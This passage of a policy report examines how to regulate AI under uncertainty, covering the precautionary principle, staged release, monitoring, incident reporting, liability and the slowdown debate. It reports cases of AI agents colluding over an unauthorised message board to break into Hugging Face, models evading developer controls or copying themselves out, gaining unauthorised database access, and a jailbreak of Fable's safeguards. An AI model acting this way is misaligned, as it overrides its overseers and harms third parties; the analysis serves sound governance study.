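Critics object that the weak form of the precautionary principle is too obvious to be useful, since hardly anyone thinks governments should act only when they are certain. It also doesn't specify how much governments should spend or how strong the evidence should be. Defenders reply that companies and governments often do use uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Under the weak form, a regulator could require better monitoring after a few worrying incidents without first proving that a disaster would follow.

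Strong forms of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners wrote in 1998, calls for precaution when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It also says the activity's supporters should bear the burden of proof. The strictest versions of the principle forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

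For AI, the effect of the strong form depends on what counts as proof of safety. A company could never prove that a general-purpose chatbot will cause no harm, so requiring such proof would amount to a permanent ban. A regulator could make the strong form workable by setting a maximum failure rate that developers can test for, such as one in 100,000, but that rate would be far too high for a failure that could kill thousands of people.

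The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Inaction has risks too, so a strong principle that forbids risky choices can forbid every choice. For example, if a regulator delays a new drug to study its side effects, patients who would have survived with it may die. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice some risks more readily than others, which makes the principle seem like a clear guide when it isn't.

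The invented table has this fault because it gives holding back a payoff of 0 in every case. Suppose the system would help hospitals catch illnesses they now miss, so that holding it back had a payoff of −90 whether or not it was dangerous. The worst payoffs would then be −1,000 for full release, −80 for staged release and −90 for holding back, and even a company using maximin would choose a staged release.

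Defenders of precaution reply that the risks on each side may be very different. If a hospital waits a year to use a good system, some patients will die in the meantime, but it can still adopt the system later, whereas a society might never recover from a large enough catastrophe. Sunstein partly accepts this and supports a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks, provided that people also consider the costs and dangers of the precautions.

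The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) narrows the principle in another way, using conditions from John Rawls. It says people should follow maximin only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that people cannot use an imaginary disaster to block any action they like.

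With the original payoffs, these conditions might justify rejecting full release if a loss of 1,000 is unacceptable and a cascade is a realistic possibility. They would not justify choosing no release over a staged release if people care about the possible gains of 60 to 80 and could bear a loss of 80. The second conclusion would change if the company planned to give the model's weights to its first thousand testers, because it could not get the copies back after discovering a problem. A cascade might then cause a loss of 1,000 under either kind of release.

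## Rules that allow for surprise: staged release, monitoring and incident reports

A staged release limits the damage only if somebody notices a problem at an early stage and can act on it. Medicines regulators have used staged release and monitoring for decades. Researchers have measured how often approved drugs turn out to have unexpected problems, but nobody has a comparable record for AI.

### The record of medicines

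In the United States, a new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. Phase 1 tests doses on 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tests the drug on up to several hundred patients, to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. Phase 3 usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. After approval, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also searches insurance and hospital records for patterns.

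Even phase 3 trials are too small to find rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its rate at one in 1,000. If ten million people then take the drug, up to 10,000 of them could have the reaction.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one new safety problem serious enough for the FDA or the manufacturer to act. Of the 123 actions, 61 added the most prominent kind of warning to a drug's label, 59 were public safety notices and 3 were withdrawals. Half of the first actions came more than 4.2 years after approval.

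Surprises were therefore common, but they usually changed how doctors used a drug and rarely ended its use. The 32% leaves out problems that nobody has noticed. Drugs the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence of benefit, had about twice the rate of later safety actions.

Doctors' reports are much better at revealing strange reactions than a rise in a common illness. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. Heart attacks are common among older people, so doctors had little reason to blame the drug when a patient had one. In 2004 a trial found that patients taking Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks and similar events as patients taking a placebo, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. Researchers need the same kind of comparison to find out whether chatbots make distressed people worse. Most side effects also go unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies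 in 2006 and found that reporting systems missed a median of 94% of side effects.

### Where the comparison with medicines fails

Software spreads much faster than a drug. OpenAI rolled out its flattering update to GPT-4o in two days. It also replaces its models quickly. ChatGPT ran on four successive GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. A safety system that took four years to find a problem would usually find it in a model the company had already retired.

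The same speed makes common problems quicker to find. OpenAI could tell within a weekend that something was wrong with the update because it had millions of conversations to look at. But having more users doesn't make a slow harm appear sooner, so a company couldn't detect emotional dependence within a week of release if it takes six months to develop.

An AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, much as a drug company can recall a drug, but it can't withdraw one whose weights it has published. People who have downloaded the weights can keep running the model, remove its safeguards by further training and pass on copies. The company can't see what they do with it or install a fix on their machines, so it has to do all its checking before it publishes the weights. It can offer the model through its own service for some months first, which would reveal many ordinary faults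 but not what people will do once they can alter the model.

AI companies also use new models internally, sometimes for months, before outsiders get access. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so rules that start at release would not have covered them. Drug companies have no equivalent stage, because they can't give staff an untested drug to help them develop the next one.

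### The laws at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to *Article 55* of the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, their developers must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
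- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

Companies can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which turns these duties into more detailed commitments. Companies that don't follow it must show compliance in another way. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, according to the European Commission's explanation of its enforcement powers. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

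In the United States, the main laws of this kind are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model, and protect employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's law is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

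| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
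| Regulator can have a model withdrawn | Yes | No | No |

For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion. A $1 million fine in California would equal about ten minutes of that revenue, so the publicity may matter more there than the fine.

California's law is stronger on internal use than the EU's rules. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets round the developer's oversight, and regularly send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI's research model may therefore have fallen outside the European rules when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

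### Harm that nobody could reasonably foresee

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society. Kolt and colleagues object that this largely ignores the unpredictable, cascading risks of complex systems. The same objection applies to California's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only "foreseeable and material" risks. A company could have foreseen that its agents might cheat on a test, but it could more plausibly argue that nobody would have foreseen 700 of them cooperating to break into another company.

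The objection is partly right, but a model can also fall under the European definition because of its reach or its actual effects, neither of which depends on foresight. The duty to report serious incidents applies whether or not anyone expected them. What counts as foreseeable also grows, and after July 2026 no large developer could easily claim that cooperation among agents was unforeseeable. The remaining gap is in the assessment before release, and it matters most when the first case is a disaster or the company is about to publish a model's weights.

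The EU has since combined the two kinds of duty in one rule. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the company lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must include ways to correct misuse that people have observed or reported, so a company can't ignore a problem just because nobody could have foreseen it at the start.

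Kolt and colleagues make three proposals for regulating systems that nobody can predict well.

**Regulators should act early and on a large scale.** Border closures do most to stop a pandemic at the start, when governments know least about the disease. Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for strong intervention in AI could similarly weaken with time, because the harm may spread too far to contain. If thousands of firms use the same faulty trading tool, regulators also need measures that reach all of them quickly, which may mean automated oversight instead of human inspectors.

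**Regulators should collect information continually and revise the rules in response.** Kolt and colleagues note that existing laws rarely specify what information would lead to a change. They see some advantage in this, since detailed rules can't anticipate every contingency. But revision can be slow. The EU's ban on sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026, 28 months after the AI Act entered into force. Flexible rules can also be loosened. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and the regulation that introduced the EU's ban also amended the AI Act to make compliance easier.

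**Regulators should accept less evidence when harm could spread quickly.** A regulator might tighten safety standards after interim red-team results, without waiting for the final ones. Kolt and colleagues argue that the cost of early intervention often grows steadily, while the harm from delay can multiply. Suppose extra safeguards cost 10 units a week, and a fault that spreads between systems does damage that starts at 1 unit a week and doubles weekly. Over ten weeks, the safeguards cost 100 units and the fault does 1,023 units of damage. If the safeguards would prevent all of it, they are worthwhile whenever the chance that the fault is real exceeds about 10%. If the damage stayed at 1 unit a week, it would total only 10 units, and the safeguards would never be worthwhile.

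The third proposal therefore depends on knowing whether a harm will spread, which tests of single agents often can't show. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, but leave the thresholds to future work.

### What staged release can catch

A company can stage a release by number of users, by type of user or by what the model is allowed to do. The possible safety measures in the Code of Practice include giving access first to vetted users, widening access in response to monitoring, and holding back the weights at first. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

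Staged release is good at catching failures that are rare but independent. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, 1% of traffic is 175 million messages a week. A chatbot that recommended a dangerous painkiller dose once in ten million messages would do so about 17 times in that week. If the week passed with no such answer, the rule of three would put the upper bound at about 43 such answers a day after full release. This assumes that someone recognises every dangerous answer. If the company's monitors noticed only one in 100, the bound would be about 4,300 a day.

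Early users can also differ from later ones. Security professionals won't ask a model what a lonely teenager would ask. The small trial of OpenAI's flattering update failed to catch the problem for another reason, which was that it measured whether users liked the replies. And a stage can have too few users to set off a cascade, or be too short for a slow harm to develop.

Companies also have to decide which changes need a new check. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code's risk process applies before a company releases a new model or significantly updates an existing one. A company could miss another problem like the flattery in OpenAI's update if it counted such updates as minor.

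### Monitoring after release

Anthropic monitors Fable partly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks dangerous. It also analyses patterns of misuse afterwards, and now keeps customers' data for 30 days to do so. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that this change harms its relations with customers.

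A monitor that makes few mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one request in a million is part of an attack, and the monitor catches 99% of these but also flags one harmless request in 1,000. If users sent 2.5 billion requests in a day, it would catch 2,475 that were part of an attack and flag about 2.5 million harmless ones. Human reviewers could not check them all, so the company would have to rely on another automated system or block many legitimate users. Anthropic chose to block many harmless requests to Fable so that it would miss fewer dangerous ones.

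Monitoring works best for behaviour that somebody has already described, because searches for new kinds of behaviour, like OpenAI's after the release of GPT-5.4, can miss rare ones. A company also sees only its own part of an interaction. If agents from five companies crash a ticket site, each company may see a few thousand ordinary purchases in its logs, and only the site's owner will see the rush. Nobody can monitor private copies of a model with published weights this way.

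### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal a surprise to people outside the company where it happened. The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that companies have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code also allows 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches and 10 for deaths. A company has to report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was responsible.

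The deadline starts when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement. Anthropic did not discover its January 2026 break-in until August, so even a one-day deadline would have produced a report seven months after the event. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission wants companies to keep records continuously, because evidence of what led to an incident is easily lost. It also notes the Commission's assurance that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies may need that assurance, because a company that searches harder for incidents will have more to report.

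Most of these rules cover harm that has already happened, so they can miss early warnings. When OpenAI's staff found agents using an unauthorised message board on 27 June, nobody outside the company had yet been hurt. California's law also counts it as an incident when a model uses deception to get round its developer's controls, even if nobody is injured, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company could still argue that a message board does not meet that description. Aviation has a broader system. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report near misses in confidence to a scheme run by NASA, which has no power to punish them.

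Incident reports are a poor basis for estimating rates, but they tell other companies what to look for, as OpenAI's announcement did for Anthropic.

### Triggers fixed in advance

Under the Code of Practice, companies must define in advance the levels of risk they will accept, and use these to decide whether to continue developing, releasing or using a model. They must also plan extra tests at set points, such as when they widen access or have used a certain amount of computing power in training.

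*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that the large developers' own policies have clear triggers but are internal and deal with one type of hazard at a time. They have no agreed response for a case that crosses categories, such as a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. They also don't cover a model that copies itself out of a company's computers and then does nothing obviously dangerous.

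Mengesha proposes a public register of responses. A government body would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do and what would trigger it. The body could then look for gaps and conflicts. A company might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if its trigger occurred and it failed to act.

OpenAI took four days to connect Hugging Face's announcement of an intrusion with its own tests. A plan filed beforehand might have shortened this delay by requiring every company running hacking tests to check its logs as soon as another company reported an intrusion by AI agents.

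Someone still has to think of an observation in advance to make it a trigger. A broad trigger, such as any unauthorised communication between agents, will catch more surprises than a narrow one but will also stop more harmless tests. It can also be hard to tell whether a model has met a trigger based on ability. METR, for example, concluded that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Companies may also resist precise triggers because they leave companies less discretion. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows a developer to lower its required safeguards if a rival passes the same threshold without them.

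### Liability and insurance

Liability gives a company a reason to look for harms that no regulator has listed. However, the law often excuses the company when nobody could have foreseen the harm. In American negligence cases, a company is generally liable only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to prove negligence. The maker can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed this defence.

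Liability also deters less when the harm could exceed what the company is worth. A firm worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, and so has too little reason to prevent it.

Compulsory insurance could make sure that victims are paid, and insurers might demand safer practices in return for lower premiums. Insurers are good at pricing losses that are frequent and largely independent, like Knight's burst champagne bottles, but AI failures may be neither. A fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day, and insurers have few past claims from which to estimate the chance of that. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from business policies. This suggests that insurers also find these risks hard to price, so a government that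 wanted full cover might have to pay for the largest losses itself.

### The suspension of Fable

Anthropic released two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered it to block all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

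Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser, claimed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, and that its own older models and those of other companies could find the same vulnerabilities.

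Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) notes that OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request, which was in effect a staged release.

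The suspension shows that a government can stop a model within hours and restore it 18 days later. Whether it prevented any harm is unknown. In the previous section's invented example, a safe system brings benefits of 100 and a disaster does harm of 1,000. If those benefits arrive evenly over a year, an 18-day suspension loses about 5, so a suspension that would prevent the disaster is worthwhile if the disaster's probability is above 0.5%. But if attackers could do the same damage with another model in 95% of cases, the probability would have to be above about 10%. Anthropic found that other models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, which an American order cannot recall.

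R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only with a physical chokepoint, which software lacks. But this case had one, because both models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. The argument is much stronger for models whose weights are public.

The procedure was weak. Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis was plausible but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. The government did not publish the order, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to. Barring foreign employees from the model could also have excluded some of the people best able to fix the problem.

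Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases, since every model has narrow jailbreaks. It still supports a legal power to block unsafe models if the process is transparent and based on technical evidence. The European Commission already has a more formal power under *Article 93* of the AI Act. It can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can hold a structured dialogue with the company first. The Commission prefers to start with informal talks about compliance. This should lead to fewer mistaken suspensions, but it could take too long if a harm were doubling every week. A law could allow an immediate suspension that expires after a fixed period unless the government shows its evidence to a court.

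A suspension also deals only with the danger that prompted it. The dispute in June was about what users could make the models do, and the new classifier was designed to block a particular kind of request. Mythos 5 was in use again by late July, when it affected real people and organisations during the UK AI Security Institute's test.

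## The dispute over how cautious to be

If governments regulate AI before they understand its risks, they may create rules that don't work and are hard to remove. If they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer harm that earlier rules would have prevented. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". It is severe for AI because the systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess.

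The British academic David Collingridge described a similar dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. AI may already be reaching that stage in some places. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks. An electricity company that has redesigned its control room around an AI system can't easily stop using it.

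Collingridge worried that technology can become too entrenched to change, and Bengio and colleagues add that a bad rule can become entrenched too. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. This is sensible for both technology and rules, but it helps less if the first serious harm could be permanent.

People can agree on how dangerous AI is and still want opposite policies. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Four nonprofits quote this figure in a lawsuit to stop Anthropic and its main rivals from developing new models (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Amodei continues to build new models, and argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits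 or leave it to authoritarian powers.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. On expected value, a delay is worthwhile if

*pfL* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance of a catastrophe without the delay, *f* is the share of that chance that the delay removes, *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, and *C* is the cost of the delay. Suppose everyone agrees that *p* is 5%, *L* is 1,000 and *C* is 10. If the delay removes half the risk, it is worth 25 and people should accept it. If it removes a tenth, it is worth only 5 and they should not. If it lets a less careful developer take the lead, *f* is negative and the delay does harm even if *C* is zero.

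### Slow down or stop until safety is shown

Supporters of a slowdown want very different things. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, according to the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but he thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

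In September, Amodei went further and called for companies to slow down now. They would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. By December, Amodei was also proposing a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI, and Anthropic was already using a 14-day version internally, as Parekh reports in *AI* (2026).

The nonprofits' lawsuit, filed in San Francisco on 12 November, asks for much more. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they want a judge to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models. They argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, such as computer systems. A day later, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response, according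 to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Other campaigners want a moratorium on superintelligence alone. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling for a ban until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

The case for all these measures is that some mistakes may be impossible to correct, and that current tests can't rule them out. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July letter wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2% to 20%, and others put it above 90%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the letter is too weak, writes that officials would immediately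 close a bridge if engineers disagreed like that about its safety.

The comparison is fair about how much risk people normally accept. But the main objection to slowing AI is that it could encourage somebody else to build more dangerous systems, which isn't a risk when closing a bridge. Anthropic wrote in June that a slowdown would probably be good if it worked, but that if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up", everyone could be less safe, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026). Amodei had earlier argued that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

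Supporters reply that this is a reason to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in game theory. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company gets more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. A penalty of 2 for racing would make slowing down the better choice whether or not the other company races.

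A penalty for racing only works if someone can detect it. Amodei therefore wants each company to give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, and Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for the others. Checking Chinese companies would be much harder, and Amodei admits that verifying compliance is a serious challenge.

The value of extra time also depends on how people would use it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to show researchers how a capable agent might misbehave. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If so, *f* is now much larger than it was in 2023. The July intrusion into Hugging Face supports his view to some extent, since investigators learned a lot from a few days with the agents' records. But nobody has measured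 how much a year of such research reduces the danger from the next, more capable model.

A complete halt could also become permanent if developers had to prove their systems safe before resuming, as the strictest versions of the precautionary principle require. One OpenAI employee who signed the letter promised to oppose "endless unachievable gates". Supporters could avoid this by stating in advance what evidence would end the halt.

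### Build resilience and reform institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think that many AI companies and their harshest critics both wrongly assume that AI's abilities will determine what happens to society. The companies therefore promise a century of progress in a few years, while the critics concentrate on slowing AI down. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations can change than on what AI can do.

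Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe, whereas some people treat the delay as the end of the discussion. They also want alignment to be only one of many defences against AI's risks, with much more effort going into resilience, which they consider the most neglected. A hospital, for example, could become more resilient by keeping backups and practising how to work without its computers.

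Resilience has an important advantage over controls on particular models because it doesn't depend on knowing which AI system will cause the trouble. The hospital's backups would help after an attack by criminals, a runaway agent or a model that someone downloaded years ago. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society will need such defences even if the leading companies behave well.

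The position is weaker if harm can spread faster than organisations adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention, but Pendleton and colleagues describe much faster adoption in infrastructure. Even slow adoption protects only against harm that organisations cause by using AI themselves. OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face whether or not it had adopted them. The plaintiffs in the November lawsuit list other such cases, including an AI system that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and one that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

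Kapoor and colleagues could reply that these cases show why resilience is urgent, because better-defended computers would have stopped some of the agents. This reply is convincing for break-ins, which victims can usually recover from. It is less convincing for an engineered pandemic or a lasting loss of control over AI, where recovery may be impossible.

They also doubt that AI is close to taking over AI research, a change that would make sudden jumps in ability more likely. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote after open-ended research projects. They acknowledge that AI has made rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, and they plan to repeat the tests with newer models. These results don't rule out a large speed-up, because a developer could automate much of its research without automating the open-ended part.

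Resilience and a slowdown are compatible. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and object mainly to treating the status quo as a goal in itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested after the Hugging Face intrusion that developers may have to control the pace of AI to give society time "to harden". Replacing old software in thousands of hospitals would take years, so people who rely most on resilience may have a strong reason to want more time.

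### Regulate as evidence comes in

A government could instead start with light rules and tighten them as it learns more. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Rishi Bommasani and other researchers, argued that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence. For example, governments could protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.

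Amodei describes Anthropic's approach to regulation in similar terms. In 2025 the company supported laws that mainly required transparency, such as California's. Amodei now thinks the risks are "clearly here" and that governments should regulate AI more like aircraft, with compulsory technical testing. Laws that adapt like this are less likely to lock in an early mistake, and companies may accept them more readily if they can see what prompted each change.

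The main objection, which Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell made in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), is that regulators who must meet a very high standard of proof before they act will systematically neglect risks that are hard to study. Industries can also demand better evidence as a way to delay regulation, as the tobacco industry did in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry did in the 1980s. The problem may be worse for AI because developers hold much of the evidence about their own systems, such as the records in which Anthropic found its break-ins.

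Casper and colleagues want the first rules to make companies and regulators look for evidence, which is close to what Bommasani and colleagues recommend. The standard of proof can also vary with how burdensome a rule is. A suspicion may be enough to require a company to keep records, while a ban on a widely used product needs a stronger case. If both groups accept this, they mostly disagree about how much evidence the more burdensome measures need.

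The evidence for a rule may be out of date before the rule takes effect. If OpenAI kept replacing ChatGPT's main model as often as it did with the GPT-5 series, a rule that took as long as the EU's ban on sexual images would take effect about a dozen models after the one that prompted it. Triggers written into the rules could reduce the delay, but not for harm that nobody has imagined.

If a disaster has never happened, there may be no direct evidence to wait for. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. This could show how much damage a particular disaster would do and whether anyone could pay for it. Anthropic warned potential investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for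 the whole insurance industry to cover. The exercise would show much less about how likely a disaster is.

### Allow AI by default and correct mistakes later

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, thinks that fear of AI "is becoming a panic" and that developers are responsible for making the technology safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of requiring government approval, so companies could release what they liked but would have to pay for the harm their products caused.

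Delay also harms people, although they are harder to identify. Amodei, who now wants a slowdown, explains this better than many people who oppose one. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year and a slowdown postpones its cure by a year, 100,000 more people will die.

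The number of people who would die because of a slowdown in AI depends on what is holding back a cure. If researchers can't find a promising drug without better AI, a year's delay to AI could delay the cure by a year. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, finding more a year later may make little difference. Supporters of fast development therefore need evidence that a lack of better AI is delaying cures, as well as evidence that AI is useful.

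Their other main argument is about China. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports Sacks' estimate that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and could lose its lead through overregulation. If this is right, the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is longer than the lead. The United States could slow down by several months without falling behind, but a longer slowdown would need Chinese cooperation, unless China's progress depends partly on America's. The argument is much stronger against a long American pause than against a few weeks of extra testing before each release.

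Critics object that correcting mistakes later only works if people survive them and the company can pay for the damage and still withdraw the model. Defenders of this approach can reply that such disasters are hypothetical, while the benefits are real and courts have long dealt with dangerous products. They could also accept special rules for the few uses that might cause permanent harm, such as designing viruses. That would make their position more plausible, but regulators would have to identify those uses in advance.

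Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves if they thought it necessary, and to stop asking for anything in return. This is difficult if companies face the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes. But if each company instead gets 3 when both race and 1 when both slow down, racing is better for everyone, so there is no dilemma and no reason to penalise racing. The two sides may therefore disagree about whether a slowdown would be good even if everybody joined in.

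Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and would give customers less for their money. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the alleged agreement consisted largely of Amodei's September essay and public replies from the other companies' leaders the same day. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman thought they could start without one. The lawsuit came within two months of another that accused these companies of refusing to stop.

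### What each position has to assume

Few people state all the assumptions behind their preferred policy. The table gives the ones that each policy needs in order to work well.

| Policy | Can people undo the harm? | How fast does harm spread? | Does waiting bring knowledge? | What does delay cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down or stop | Not always | Possibly too fast for governments to respond | Yes, if researchers can study the danger before it arrives | Less than the catastrophe it might prevent |
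| Build resilience | Usually, with preparation | Slowly enough for institutions to adapt | Yes, mostly from watching AI in use | Lost benefits, though a short delay can help institutions prepare |
| Regulate as evidence comes in | Yes, at least for the early harms | Slowly enough for new rules to catch up | Yes, if companies have to collect and share evidence | Some harm while regulators wait for proof |
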